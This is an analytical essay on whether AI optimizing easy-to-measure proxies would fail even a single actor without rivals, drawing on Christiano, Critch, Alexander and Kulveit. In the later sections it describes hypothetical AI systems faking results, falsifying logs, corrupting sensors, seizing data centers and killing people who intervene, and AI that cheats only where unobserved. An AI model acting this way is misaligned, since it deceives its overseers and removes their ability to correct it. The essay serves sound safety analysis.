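# Would a single actor without rivals still be failed by AI that optimizes what is easy to measure?

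## What the question asks and how removing competition tests it

Governments, companies and schools use numbers to guide their decisions. School systems track test scores because they care about education, and governments track GDP because they care about welfare. Each number is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something people value, and it nearly always leaves out part of what they value. People have long worried about proxies, and AI makes the worry more serious because AI systems learn largely by searching for whatever raises a score, and they can search much harder than people can. Several writers on AI risk fear that this will gradually erode the things people value but don't measure.

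Writers disagree about why AI that optimizes what is easy to measure would fail people. Some blame rivalry and argue that a company or country that pauses to protect what it can't measure will lose to one that doesn't. Others blame the optimization of a measurable score, and expect a single decision-maker without competitors to go wrong in much the same way. One way to test these explanations is to remove the rivals, at least in a thought experiment, and see whether the failure still happens.

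### Christiano's account of measurable goals

The best-known version of the worry is Part I of *What failure looks like* (2019), a short post by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want. Suppose someone wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob's behavior and search it for the approach most likely to succeed. The result comes quickly and is easy to count. Now suppose they want to help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, which depends on whether her election would help create the kind of society he wants. Trial and error won't work for this, so they have to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well.

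In Christiano's examples, reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime. Raising someone's reported life satisfaction is easier to measure than helping them live a good life, and increasing wealth on paper is easier to measure than increasing real control over resources. People already do better at the easier-to-measure goal in each case. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap because it can try a huge number of strategies for any goal that gives quick feedback.

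One commenter, Tobias Baumann, asked why AI would worsen the bias toward what is easy to measure, since human organizations also have it and a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue other goals too. Christiano replied that "machine learning" mostly refers to techniques for trying many things and doing more of what works. He agreed that AI need not have this bias. His account is therefore a forecast about these techniques, for the case where nobody has found a better one.

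The decline Christiano describes is gradual. Police forces use AI to reduce complaints and increase people's sense of security, and for a while both numbers improve along with actual safety. Later the numbers stop reflecting safety, and the easiest way to improve them is to hide failures and suppress complaints. People notice, so they fix the proxy or add a rule against the latest abuse, which works for some time. But as the whole system gets more complicated, finding the next fix becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people leave that job to trial and error too, aimed at some other measurable target. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano pictures a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains. That would explain why the fixes stop working, since hardly anyone could tell a good one from a bad one.

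A smaller version of the police example has arguably happened already, without AI. In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, Sam Clarke (2020) describes CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and that feeds into officers' pay and promotion. Clarke cites a podcast's account that reported crime in New York was down 80% at a time when officers in interviews put the fall at about 40%. A podcast is weak evidence for such precise figures. Crime does seem to have fallen, though, and people eventually caught the misreporting, so this is a better example of the patchable stage than of the final one.

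### Two readings of the same post

Christiano thinks competition is part of what would stop people from switching the systems off. Some states may slow down, he writes, but they will "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily." On this reading, many people see the problem and want to act, but each is afraid to act alone. Andrew Critch later based a scenario about automated companies, the "Production Web," on that fear.

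Near the top of the post, though, Christiano considers a fast takeoff, in which AI capabilities grow too quickly for broad deployment. He thinks the basic problems would be essentially the same, "just occurring within an AI lab rather than across the world." In the comments he describes Part I as the case "where our only problem is specifying goals." If that is right, the failure does not depend on rivalry between states.

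Neither passage settles the question. The remark about the lab is a single sentence with no argument, and it covers both halves of the post, including the second, which is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves. A lab in a fast takeoff may also have spent the previous five years racing other labs, so it isn't a clear example of a world without competition. The remark about falling behind is also less one-sided than it looks, because Christiano adds that appearing prosperous is itself one of the measurable goals the system pursues. A state that slowed down would look poorer by its own measures, which could deter its leaders from slowing down even if it had no rivals.

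Clarke identified five ways Part I could become permanent. Only one is competition between actors who would all be better off showing restraint. The others are lobbying by people who profit from the systems, honest disagreement about whether things are going badly, dependence on AI after people have lost the skills to replace it, and resistance from the AI systems themselves. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that dependence and resistance were his main reasons for expecting the situation to last, and that the other mechanisms, including competition, were less important. This is one researcher's ranking, and the mechanisms also reinforce each other. Clarke points out, for example, that disagreement makes it harder for competitors to agree on a remedy. Still, someone can take Part I seriously without thinking that competition is the main reason it would become permanent.

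### The terms

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) uses "proxy failure" in a weak sense, for any divergence between a proxy and the goal behind it. Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* uses it in a strong sense, for cases where, as someone maximizes the proxy, the thing they actually care about eventually declines. The strong sense is the one that matters for fears about AI. The standard example, which John and colleagues retell, comes from colonial Hanoi. In 1902 French officials offered one cent for every rat tail. Residents brought in thousands, but tailless rats started turning up around the city, and some people bred rats for the bounty. When the officials cancelled the scheme, the breeders released their rats, and the rat population surged.

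In Hanoi, a single government offered a single rat bounty. John and colleagues give two conditions for the pressure toward proxy failure: the proxy has consequences for the people or systems subject to it, and the situation is complex enough to offer ways to raise the proxy without serving the goal. Neither condition requires a second regulator competing with the first.

Outer misalignment is the version of this problem that arises in training an AI. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines the outer alignment problem as closing the gap between the objective that programmers train a system on and the goal they intended. A company that wants its news feed to inform people, and trains it to collect clicks, has an outer misalignment. (The paper also discusses an inner problem, in which the trained system ends up pursuing something other than even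 its training objective.)

Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* calls an AI intent-aligned when it is trying to do what its operator wants. The standard doesn't require success, so an assistant who misreads a calendar and books the wrong flight is still aligned. It also doesn't require the operator to want anything worth having. An AI that faithfully serves a police chief who wants better statistics is intent-aligned, even though the statistics can become a worse measure of crime. Clarke worries in a footnote that Part I could happen even after a satisfactory solution to intent alignment, and the police chief example shows one way it might.

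Coordination failure occurs when several actors end up with an outcome that all of them like less than one they could have agreed on. Two AI developers might both prefer to test each new model for six months, yet both test for one month because each expects the other to. Economists often use the term more strictly: the encyclopedia entry *Coordination Failure* reserves it for players stuck in the worse of two stable outcomes, where neither can reach the better one by acting alone. If the developers are in that position, a credible announcement may be enough to get them to test for longer, because once both test for six months neither wants to go back. If each would still gain by cutting its tests short while the other kept its word, they need somebody to enforce the deal. The looser definition covers both situations, but the right policy depends on which one the developers are in.

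### The logic of the test

The failure has two possible causes, rivals and a bad proxy, and each may be present or absent. A proxy is bad here if it stops tracking what people value when it is optimized as much as it actually will be. For example, a step counter is a fine proxy for health until someone finds a way to raise the count without exercising.

| | Good proxy | Bad proxy |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals** | Each actor's AI serves it well. The actors may still race each other into something none of them wanted. | The world of Part I. The score rises, unmeasured values suffer, and anyone who stops falls behind. |
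| **No rivals** | Neither suspected cause is present. | One actor pursues a misleading score and is free to stop. This is the disputed case. |

Removing competition means moving from the upper right of the table to the lower right. If a bad proxy and rivalry are each enough to cause the failure, it still happens after the move because the proxy is still bad. If the failure needs both, removing competition prevents it, and so would fixing the proxy while rivals remain. Similarly, if a cellar floods because heavy rain meets a blocked drain, either clearing the drain or a week of dry weather would have prevented the flood. There is little point in arguing over which was the real cause, but it does make sense to ask which one somebody could have changed.

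Removing competition can't show whether rivalry alone would cause the failure. If the failure persists without rivals, a bad proxy is enough to cause it, but rivalry might also be enough, even with a good proxy. If the failure disappears, it may have needed both causes, or rivalry may have caused it with little contribution from the proxy. Separating these possibilities requires also looking at the upper left of the table, where rivals have AI systems that serve them well.

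The lower right is not purely hypothetical. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* retells the story of George Dantzig, who invented an efficient method for solving linear optimization problems in the 1940s and later used it to plan his own diet. He told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. It recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate sensibly. Dantzig had no competitor, so the story shows that a bad proxy can produce a bad answer without rivals. He came to no harm, because the mistake was obvious and he lost nothing by dropping the project. Part I is about mistakes that are not obvious, so the story leaves open whether a lone actor would act on a bad answer that looked good.

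The two causes may also not be independent, because competition can make proxies worse. Oliver Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, argues that any proxy in a competitive system becomes a target for the competitors, and that the pressure can prevent people from pursuing a goal they all share. If rivalry spoils the measure, removing the rivals partly repairs it, so the move in the table is diagonal, with both causes changing together.

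But many proxies are bad from the start for reasons other than competition. *Building less-flawed metrics* gives the example of the h-index, a citation score for scientists that was designed largely around the data that happened to be available. John and colleagues list three general limits on anyone who regulates anything: they can't observe abstract goals directly, they can't foresee every consequence, and they have to rank options on a single scale to choose between them consistently. An actor without rivals would still face all three limits. So removing competition would probably improve some proxies and leave many others about as bad as they were.

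### Three ways to remove competition

"No competition" could mean quite different things, and the three arrangements that come up most often each leave something in place.

A monopoly doesn't have to fear losing customers to a rival that cut more corners, but its owners still want profit. Christiano expects companies that deliver value "as measured by profit" to end up mostly manipulating consumers and capturing regulators, along with extortion and theft, and a company can do all of that without competitors. Clarke's example of regulatory capture is Facebook, which spent $17 million on lobbying in 2019 while the US government was considering new rules. A monopoly does have more room to spend some of its profit on things it can't measure and still survive. Whether it would do so depends on what its owners want and on what its managers report to them.

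World government goes further, since it ends military and economic rivalry between states. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a single decision-making body at the highest level a "singleton." But officials in a world government would still have careers to protect. Clarke describes a police chief who realizes that a cheap predictive algorithm is biased but can't easily drop it, because reported crime would probably rise and hurt the chief's prospects. Clarke classes this as competition between actors. Yet the pressure comes from superiors who judge the chief by a number, and a world state with a police force would have such superiors too. This rivalry is internal, so ending rivalry between states would not remove it.

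Shah applied the test to this example by asking whether someone with dictatorial power and time to think about the long term would really give up lower crime and lower costs to have only human bias instead of algorithmic bias. He wasn't sure. Clarke conceded the point, but added that choosing the algorithm might entrench such systems and do more harm later. So removing rivals can also show that a supposed failure was a trade-off that a thoughtful person in sole charge might accept.

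With a sole AI developer, labs no longer race each other, which removes one reason to skimp on testing. The developer still has to train its systems on feedback it can collect, so outer misalignment remains a problem. This arrangement is the closest to Christiano's remark about a fast takeoff inside one lab. If the developer sells its model to every airline and every army, those customers will still compete with each other, and each will want the model tuned to its own targets. The developer could refuse if it wanted to, a power that no lab in a crowded market has.

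Even if all three were combined in a world state that owned the only developer and ran every business, departments inside it would still compete for budgets. An actor with no external or internal rivals is easier to model mathematically than to find in history, so formal models of a single optimizer are useful even though they bear little resemblance to any government.

### What hangs on the answer

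On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, a figure that already allows for the chance that everything goes fine. If he is right, even a modest improvement would be worth a lot, and there are two quite different places to put the effort.

If rivalry causes most of the damage, the remedy is agreements between competitors on shared testing standards, limits, and ways to check compliance. If the proxies cause most of it, an agreement mainly provides time to find better ways to specify what people want and check whether they are getting it. Christiano used similar language in a related debate, about AI systems taking power by force, where he was wary of making unity and stability "seem like a solution rather than a stopgap." If the failure needs both causes, fixing either would be enough, so it makes sense to work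 on whichever is easier to fix. That could well differ between AI in policing and AI in weapons, because rivals are mostly colleagues in policing but not in weapons.

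## The view that competition does the damage

The case for blaming competition is older than Christiano's post, and its general form has little to do with AI. In the best-known version, *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) asks why people keep up arrangements that all of them hate. Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, is his name for whatever keeps such arrangements going. His answer is that people are competing on a single measure, and someone finds a way to score higher by giving up something the measure leaves out. The others then have to give it up too or lose. Eventually they all rank about where they did before, but without the thing they gave up.

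In one of his examples, a few rats reach an island full of food, where they lounge and make art. They breed until the island can't feed any more of them. Then one sect abandons art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. After enough generations, no rat makes art. This can happen even if every artist still loves art, because the artists leave fewer descendants.

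In another example, a thousand companies each run one fish farm on the same lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's income by $1 a month, so when all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter that stops one farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every owner runs a filter, they each earn $700. Then an owner called Steve switches his off and earns $999, while the others earn $699. Others copy him, and once 400 farms are polluting, Steve earns $600, less than if everyone had kept filtering, and the owners who still filter earn $300. All but one of the owners then sign a pact to filter, but the holdout earns $999 and the pact starts to break down.

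Whatever the others do, each owner saves $300 a month by switching off his filter and loses only $1, because the other $999 of damage falls on his neighbors. If one company bought the whole lake, each filter would still cost $300 a month but would save the company $1,000, so the company would keep all thousand filters on even if it were just as greedy as Steve.

Nintil's blog reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, objects that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish people, and that niceness could win if they were only 95% selfish. Mild decency can protect a value when doing so is cheap, but here the filter costs too much. Suppose a 95% selfish owner values a neighbor's dollar at five cents. He counts the $999 of damage to his neighbors as about $50, much less than the $299 he gains by switching off his filter, so he still switches it off. He would keep running a filter that cost less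 than about $51.

The lake example suits Alexander's side because the pollution costs the owners money. He also imagines coffee growers who discover a pesticide that raises their yield but makes their customers sick, without the customers knowing. A grower with no rivals would be tempted too, since the extra coffee is worth money. But a grower with scruples can refuse to spray if he has no rivals, while in a crowded market he may go out of business and leave the trade to growers who spray.

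### Why a single power looks like a way out

Alexander thinks four things have kept competition from consuming everything so far. The first two are spare resources and physical limits (starved workers don't get much done, for example). The third is that companies and politicians have to please customers, workers and voters, and the fourth is that people coordinate through laws and customs. He expects technology to weaken the first three. For example, a coffee plantation has to treat its pickers well enough that they turn up for work, but only until somebody invents a robot that picks coffee.

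That leaves coordination. A government can order all the fish farms to run filters and punish the ones that don't. But governments also compete with each other, and a country that isolated itself to protect its values would still face foreign armies and companies. Alexander concludes that nothing short of "a Gardener over the entire universe" would be secure. He thinks superintelligent AI could make this possible, because an AI that improved itself quickly enough might get so far ahead that it could suppress all competition permanently.

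Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) had reached a similar conclusion ten years earlier. It describes futures in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organization but gradually eliminates every kind of being that people care about. Bostrom argues that, under certain conditions, the only possible remedy is a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits help intelligent life to spread. On the rats' island, this might mean feeding the artists so that they leave as many descendants as everyone else. The policy has to be global because a sect outside its reach could keep growing at the artists' expense.

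*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a single decision-making body that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. Alexander describes a monarch as someone who has permanently won all competitions, but several readers objected that real monarchs still have to compete because they depend on generals and officials who could replace them. A singleton in Bostrom's sense avoids that problem at the top because it can prevent internal threats too, although its lower-level officials might still compete for promotion.

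Alexander doesn't think unity is enough. He counts a superintelligence that fills the universe with paperclips as one of the two ways to lose everything, and he admits that central control risks producing a Stalin. His gardener already optimizes for human values, so it belongs in the lower left of the earlier table, where there are no rivals and the proxy is good. Nobody disputes that case. His argument supports the claim that values people can't measure are unsafe as long as rivals can gain by sacrificing them. We can learn much less from it about a gardener with a bad proxy.

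### The Production Web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how this kind of competition might look among companies run by AI. In the story, rival software firms sell tools that help managers make more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work, so they let it run their staff directly. Companies that hold back start to lose business. The tools spread through almost every industry, and some companies replace their chief executives.

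Companies that are mostly automated can negotiate much faster than companies run by people, and over time they trade more and more with each other. A group of them in materials, real estate, construction and utilities joins up with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can supply all their own needs, forming a closed loop called the production web. Within a few years most of the companies in it have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages, and everyone else enjoys very cheap goods.

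Then oversight fails. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Legal cases against them are hard to bring because antitrust policy focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting bargains. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, people rely on the web for their basic needs and can't shut it down. The companies no longer need people, so less and less of their activity benefits anyone. Eventually they use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need to survive but the machines don't.

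*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) summarizes a revised version of the story in four steps. AI spreads while it helps its users. Competitive pressure leads institutions to hand control to it gradually. People fail to agree on when to slow down or stop. Finally, the companies in the closed loop have no commercial reason to protect human well-being.

Competition enters at the second step in two ways. Companies automate internally to work faster, and they prefer automated partners because those deals close faster. A company that kept its human staff might therefore make an excellent product and still struggle to find suppliers, because suppliers don't want to wait a week for its purchasing department.

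The story also contains a bad proxy. In 2021 Critch loosely described the companies' objective as "maximizing production." In the 2023 version it is a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which the software learned by imitating human business leaders. Competition explains why nobody can switch the software off without falling behind, but not why the software was pursuing that mixture, and Critch's critics focused mainly on this gap.

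### Why it wouldn't matter who went first

Critch's more unusual claim is that the outcome hardly depends on who does what. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The group still gets there even if different people lead at different times. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps.

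Critch makes the point by retelling the story with some parts changed. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate themselves instead of losing the companies' business, and governments demand detailed reports on how the companies benefit society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies and enjoy a boom, and stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. All the versions end the same way. He describes competitive pressure as a control loop, a mechanism that pushes a system back on course after a disturbance, as a thermostat does with room temperature.

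If Critch is right, fixing or shutting down one AI system or one company won't stop the process, because another will take its place. Changing the structure of the whole market might be easier than changing one participant, just as it can be easier to talk a whole group out of going to a restaurant than to talk one hungry person out of going with them. Critch considers work on individual systems and work on market structure both valuable and probably necessary.

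The retellings illustrate the claim but can do little to establish it, since Critch wrote all of them and chose the ending. An outcome that doesn't depend on who acts can also still depend on what the actors want. The walkers reach the restaurant under any leader because they are all hungry. If they had all just eaten, nobody would go. Critch accepts something like this when he says that a natural remedy is to give *all* of the agents strong preferences against human extinction. Including all of them is the difficult part, because where competition is fierce, a few companies that ignore the remedy can take business from those that adopt it.

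In the discussion below the post, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance of a race this century in which two or more cultures gradually give up control over their technology until humanity dies out, without anyone intending it. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at no more than about 3%. He said both estimates had fallen significantly over the previous three years or so because computer scientists had begun to discuss such risks more openly and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

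These are one researcher's betting odds, not the output of a model. They show how seriously he took competition compared with the more familiar fear of a single AI seizing power. But they don't include his odds for a single actor that fails slowly, such as a world state that ruins itself over fifty years by chasing bad statistics. That would not be a race between cultures, and it might not involve a takeover.

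### When people are no longer needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general argument, which doesn't require any AI to seek power. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they can't run without human labor and thought. The second reason is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen it disappear. About 60% of US GDP pays for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the buyer earns wages too. If AI does most of the work, wages no longer connect production to people's needs in this way.

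Several of the mechanisms that Kulveit and colleagues describe depend on rivals. Companies that keep strict human oversight lose out to companies that hand decisions to AI. Investors move their money to businesses that can copy AI workers for the cost of computing power, while human experts take years to train. AI systems may also outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure at every level, so that decision-makers who resist replacing people eventually lose their places to others who don't. An executive who keeps the human staff for their own sake might be replaced, and the staff might still lose their jobs.

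Other mechanisms would work without any rival. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits rather than on its citizens' labor has little incentive to represent them. Workers whom an employer can replace with software lose the power to strike, even if there is only one employer. People stop training for jobs they expect AI to take over, which makes the change harder to reverse. AI may also work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee, and it could give a state far more influence over what its citizens believe.

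Competition is a strong reason to replace people with AI, but not the only one, since a monopolist or a world government might do it just to save money. A monopolist could also keep people on and survive, which a company in a crowded market might not be able to do. Once people have been replaced, their loss of influence no longer depends on competition. Ending competition at that stage would still leave citizens with a government that doesn't need them.

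In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, GDP grows quickly and people may even stay rich, while a shrinking share of the economy responds to their wishes. Anyone relying on the usual figures would think things were going well, which makes the problem harder to notice. This resembles Part I of Christiano's post, except that here the failure happens because people have lost their place in the economy, and the good numbers mainly hide it.

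### The automated chief executive

Christiano didn't find the Production Web convincing as a story about competition. In the comments, he and another alignment researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, pointed out that the companies in it don't seem to serve their own owners. Competition can explain why companies produce and invest so much, but not why the proceeds never reach the shareholders. A company whose AI served its shareholders would also automate, join the trading network and produce as efficiently as possible, but it would then give them what they wanted. If food and oxygen were running short, it would work as hard to secure them as it does to build factories. Christiano also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't tell the board what was going wrong.

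Critch answered with a story about how the conversations stop. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, which keeps its decisions close to what the board wants. Then the board notices that the meetings slow the company down and tells the AI to act without them more and more often. The AI may warn that its decisions will become less faithful to the board's wishes. The board replies, "Do it anyway; done is better than perfect." Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement. Critch sees this as a bargaining failure between companies in which the AI has followed its instructions throughout.

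Christiano thought the AI in this story was plainly misaligned. In his view, alignment research exists to solve exactly this kind of problem, where an AI keeps him happy from day to day while drifting further from what he really wants, or behaves well only while someone can check, knowing that its other actions will lead to his death. He did agree that an aligned AI wouldn't automatically be good at bargaining.

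Part of the disagreement is about whether "aligned" is a matter of degree. Critch complained that Christiano used it as a yes-or-no label, and said this was dangerous because numbers very close to 1 are not the same as 1. Multiplying 1 by itself always gives 1, but even a small shortfall compounds. If each decision by the automated chief executive preserves 99.99% of what the board cares about, about 90% remains after 1,000 decisions, about 37% after 10,000, and practically none after a million. The board can tolerate this if it meets the AI every 1,000 decisions and repairs the damage, but not if it has stopped holding those meetings.

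The sum assumes that small errors build up and that only the board corrects them. An AI trying to serve the board might look for its own mistakes and fix them, so a nearly aligned system would become more aligned over time. Critch raised this possibility himself but doubted that it would hold for more than a narrow range of systems. It matters more than whether alignment is treated as a label or a scale, because Christiano said he was happy to use a scale and objected that the AI in the story would score badly on it.

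Another commenter suggested that the answer depends on how much work a check-in takes. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, the AI is only slightly misaligned, and a board that skips the check-in does so because of competition. If it takes a large share of the effort that went into training the AI, the AI was never close to aligned. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to get much harder as AI systems became more capable, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for the market.

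Critch's story seems to combine two different machines. The first honestly warns the board, is overruled, and then does its best at the speed the board demands. It is intent-aligned, and competition is to blame for the rushed decisions. The second keeps the board satisfied while it uses up the oxygen. It isn't trying to do what the board wants, and slower competitors wouldn't make it safe, though they would give the board more time to catch it. To show that competition does the damage, Critch needs the first machine, but the story's ending is easier to explain with the second.

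He later offered a cleaner example. Two cultures both want to preserve human values, but a subculture grows inside one of them that cares about efficient business above all else. The change is too subtle to make the two cultures' leaders negotiate. The first culture grows stronger, and the second lets a similar subculture develop in order to compete. The AI systems in this example do what their users want, and the harm comes from which users gain power. Christiano asked why people who care only about power would beat people who care about human flourishing and invest just as carefully. He thought any such advantage would be far too small to matter, unless aligning individual AI systems turns out to be hard.

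Another commenter asked why the automated chief executives wouldn't solve the problem for everyone. Each could warn its board, propose a slowdown and start negotiating with the others, many of which would be trying to do the same. Critch answered that AI systems may reach agreements about simple goals, such as producing more, but fail to agree on complicated ones, such as protecting human values. This part of his argument comes closest to the worry about measurement. A deal over tons of steel is easier to reach than one over whether people are living well, if only because both sides can check how much steel was delivered.

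Christiano wasn't persuaded, and asked why Chinese and American makers of the same product would cooperate better than China and the United States do. A company that gave its know-how to foreign rivals would lose money and shrink. Critch suggested that two monopolies in the web might agree to charge each other lower prices because both would gain. That is possible, but companies already make deals like that, and his suggestion doesn't explain why the deals would leave their owners out.

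Critch also named antitrust law as an obstacle to the bargain he wanted, because competitors that agree to slow down together can look like a cartel. A sole developer could slow down without anyone else's agreement.

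## The view that a single actor would fail too

A sole developer that can slow down whenever it likes might still build AI that fails it. The argument for expecting this is short:

1. Developers train AI systems on results that somebody can evaluate.
2. Evaluation misses part of what people care about.
3. Stronger systems get better at finding the gap, meaning ways to score well without giving people what they wanted.
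4. Nothing in these steps involves a rival, so the failure would still happen if there weren't any.

Each step sounds reasonable, and it's hard to deny that evaluation misses *something*. But the argument could support a conclusion anywhere from mild disappointment to catastrophe, depending on how strong a version of each premise is true.

### Testing the premises

Developers could in principle avoid training on results by checking how a system makes its decisions, but Christiano doubts that this will stay practical. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he compares the situation to breeding an organism by looking at how well it does and ignoring how it decides what to do. He expects AI systems to have seen far more data about their fields than any person has, and to think much faster, so people will increasingly try what the AI suggests and see what happens. A world government would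 have this problem too. But Christiano agreed with an audience member that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if they deploy fewer and put more human work into each. A single actor could decide to do that, while a company with rivals might not be able to.

An evaluation can fail by leaving something out or by measuring it in a way that is easy to manipulate. A count of reported crimes leaves out whether people trust the police, and an officer can lower the count by not recording a burglary. More audits and cameras help prevent that manipulation, but they don't help evaluate things that nobody knows how to measure.

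Another audience member asked how much of the problem would go away if an AI treated people's feedback as evidence about what they want, instead of treating good feedback as the goal. Such an AI would gain nothing by forging an audit, since a forged audit contains no information about what its owner wants. Christiano replied that the key questions would then be what the AI initially believes about people's wishes and how it turns observations into evidence. If designers get either of these wrong, what the AI pursues will again differ from what people want. Getting them right is hard even for designers with plenty of time, though competition might rush them.

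The least certain premise is that stronger systems will exploit the gap. Christiano describes how a system might flatter the person who grades it, write code that tricks the tests it expects, or falsify the logs that people will check later. At the extreme, AI systems could collectively take control from people so that nobody can ever go back and lower their scores. Giving a low score to a small cheat that people catch could teach the system not to cheat, or to cheat only where nobody will find out. Either behavior avoids the low score, and Christiano thinks it's unclear which one training would produce.

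He doesn't expect a steady progression from flattery to takeover either, because a system loses reward when people discover a half-hearted cheat. A long stretch of good behavior would therefore be weak evidence that the system has learned the right lesson, since it would fit both lessons. In 2023 he called the danger plausible and expected that, if it was real, clear experimental evidence would probably appear beforehand. How much damage a system does by exploiting a gap is a separate question, partly a mathematical one about optimizing an incomplete objective.

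Rivals could still make a difference even though the premises don't mention them. They could affect how far each premise is true, for example by rushing people into deploying systems they don't understand. The premises also lead only to an AI that scores well while doing something its owner wouldn't want. They don't settle whether the owner can then stop it.

### Christiano's story of the deceived sensors

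In 2021 Christiano published a short story about where these premises lead. Compared with what he expects, alignment in the story is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is still worse. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. Its AI systems keep trying to do what people will evaluate well, and never develop an unrelated goal of their own.

AI systems start running factories, warehouses and construction, managing investments, and helping design military drones. Investors fear missing out, and the US defense establishment wants the boom to go at least as fast as China's. Before long, people can no longer tell by looking whether a factory design is good, so they judge it by results. Shareholders get paid, new products sell, and American cities stay safe in war games.

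Some of the results turn out to be fake. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report a great quarter. In one war game, the drones let the enemy take a city, as long as the enemy corrupts the communications so everything looks fine. People fix these problems without much trouble by giving the AI a large penalty when a fraud comes to light, auditing the auditors, and adding satellites and cameras. The AI systems learn to avoid anything that would look suspicious a year later.

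These fixes work for a long time, and people become healthier and happier in every way they can measure. But AI systems now also build and run the sensors, and the only way to find out whether a factory makes widgets or weapons is to ask another AI. People have trained watchdog systems to warn them of danger, but the watchdogs can always come up with something frightening, so people stop listening. Eventually AI systems insert security flaws into the sensors, seize the data centers and permanently replace the records with good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

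Some of these events need a competitor, and others would happen under a single government or a single developer:

| Event | Does it need a competitor? | Under one government or developer |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over factories, investment and weapons design | No, but rivalry speeds it up | Likely for factories and investment, perhaps more slowly |
| People judge AI by its results | No | Happens anyway |
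| AI systems fake good results | No, although the war game needs an enemy | A state factory could deceive its ministry in the same way |
| People add audits, sensors and penalties | No | Happens anyway |
| Frightened people keep the system running | Largely, since a country that stops alone becomes militarily irrelevant | The government could stop, if it wanted to |
| Drones steal and kidnap, so cities automate their defenses | It needs criminals but no rival state | Depends on who can get hold of drones |
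| People want safety rules that don't reduce competitiveness | Yes | The government could accept the cost |
| Nobody can tell real warnings from false ones | No | Happens anyway |
| Machines corrupt the sensors and take control | No | Happens if nobody has stopped them by then |

Only two of the nine events depend mainly on an outside rival, but one of them is the last good chance to escape, so counting events understates the importance of rivalry. People still understand enough then to let the new factories sit idle while experts work out what is going on. They keep going because their AI systems show them good forecasts of what would happen if they stopped and China didn't. A world government could pause without anyone punishing it, though it might not want to, since its citizens would be getting beautiful new homes and couldn't point to any harm.

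Competition is a much weaker explanation for why the sensors fail. Christiano said in the comments that sensors and occasional expensive audits weren't slowing people down much, even compared with using AI systems that nobody had tried to make safe. People in the story could afford better checks, but they don't know how to build them. They can use the existing sensors to develop new ones, but the new ones will only be as good as the measurements used to test them. Real improvement comes from people anticipating what might go wrong, and by the end that is hopelessly slow. A world government with an equally fast economy would have the same problem.

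Removing rivals could help a lot by slowing the adoption of AI, even if all three premises about AI still held. Christiano guessed that getting from a "kind-of-weird world" to one in which technology transforms everything would take between 3 and 30 years, and he set his story near the fast end. He thought a much slower version would be significantly less scary, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems, and he named competition between the US and China as one thing that could make adoption very fast.

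A commenter asked why some inspector AI wouldn't expose the plot to earn a reward. Christiano answered that people must be unable to recognize the plot as bad even after someone points out all the tricks, perhaps because it relies on tiny machines or on interactions between computer systems that no human can follow. He considered this one of the story's more pessimistic assumptions and thought it more likely that people would have enough time for AI to help them solve alignment first. A sole developer would rely on the same hope, since its inspectors would also have to explain their findings to people.

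Christiano allows that a single actor could avoid this failure. When Critch asked how the systems in the story had become misaligned, Christiano said that people could have avoided the outcome in many ways, such as through a strong and sufficiently competent world government. This is a significant concession to the other side, but it depends on the government being competent, because one that judged its AI only by reported results would make the same mistake as everyone in the story.

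### Is it ordinary misalignment?

Critch also asked which machines in the story were misaligned, and Christiano said all of them. Each one looks for plans that people will judge to be good in hindsight, regardless of whether people actually get what they want. An aligned watchdog would explain to people how somebody might corrupt the sensors. Because each machine is misaligned on its own, a person who owned just one would have the same problem.

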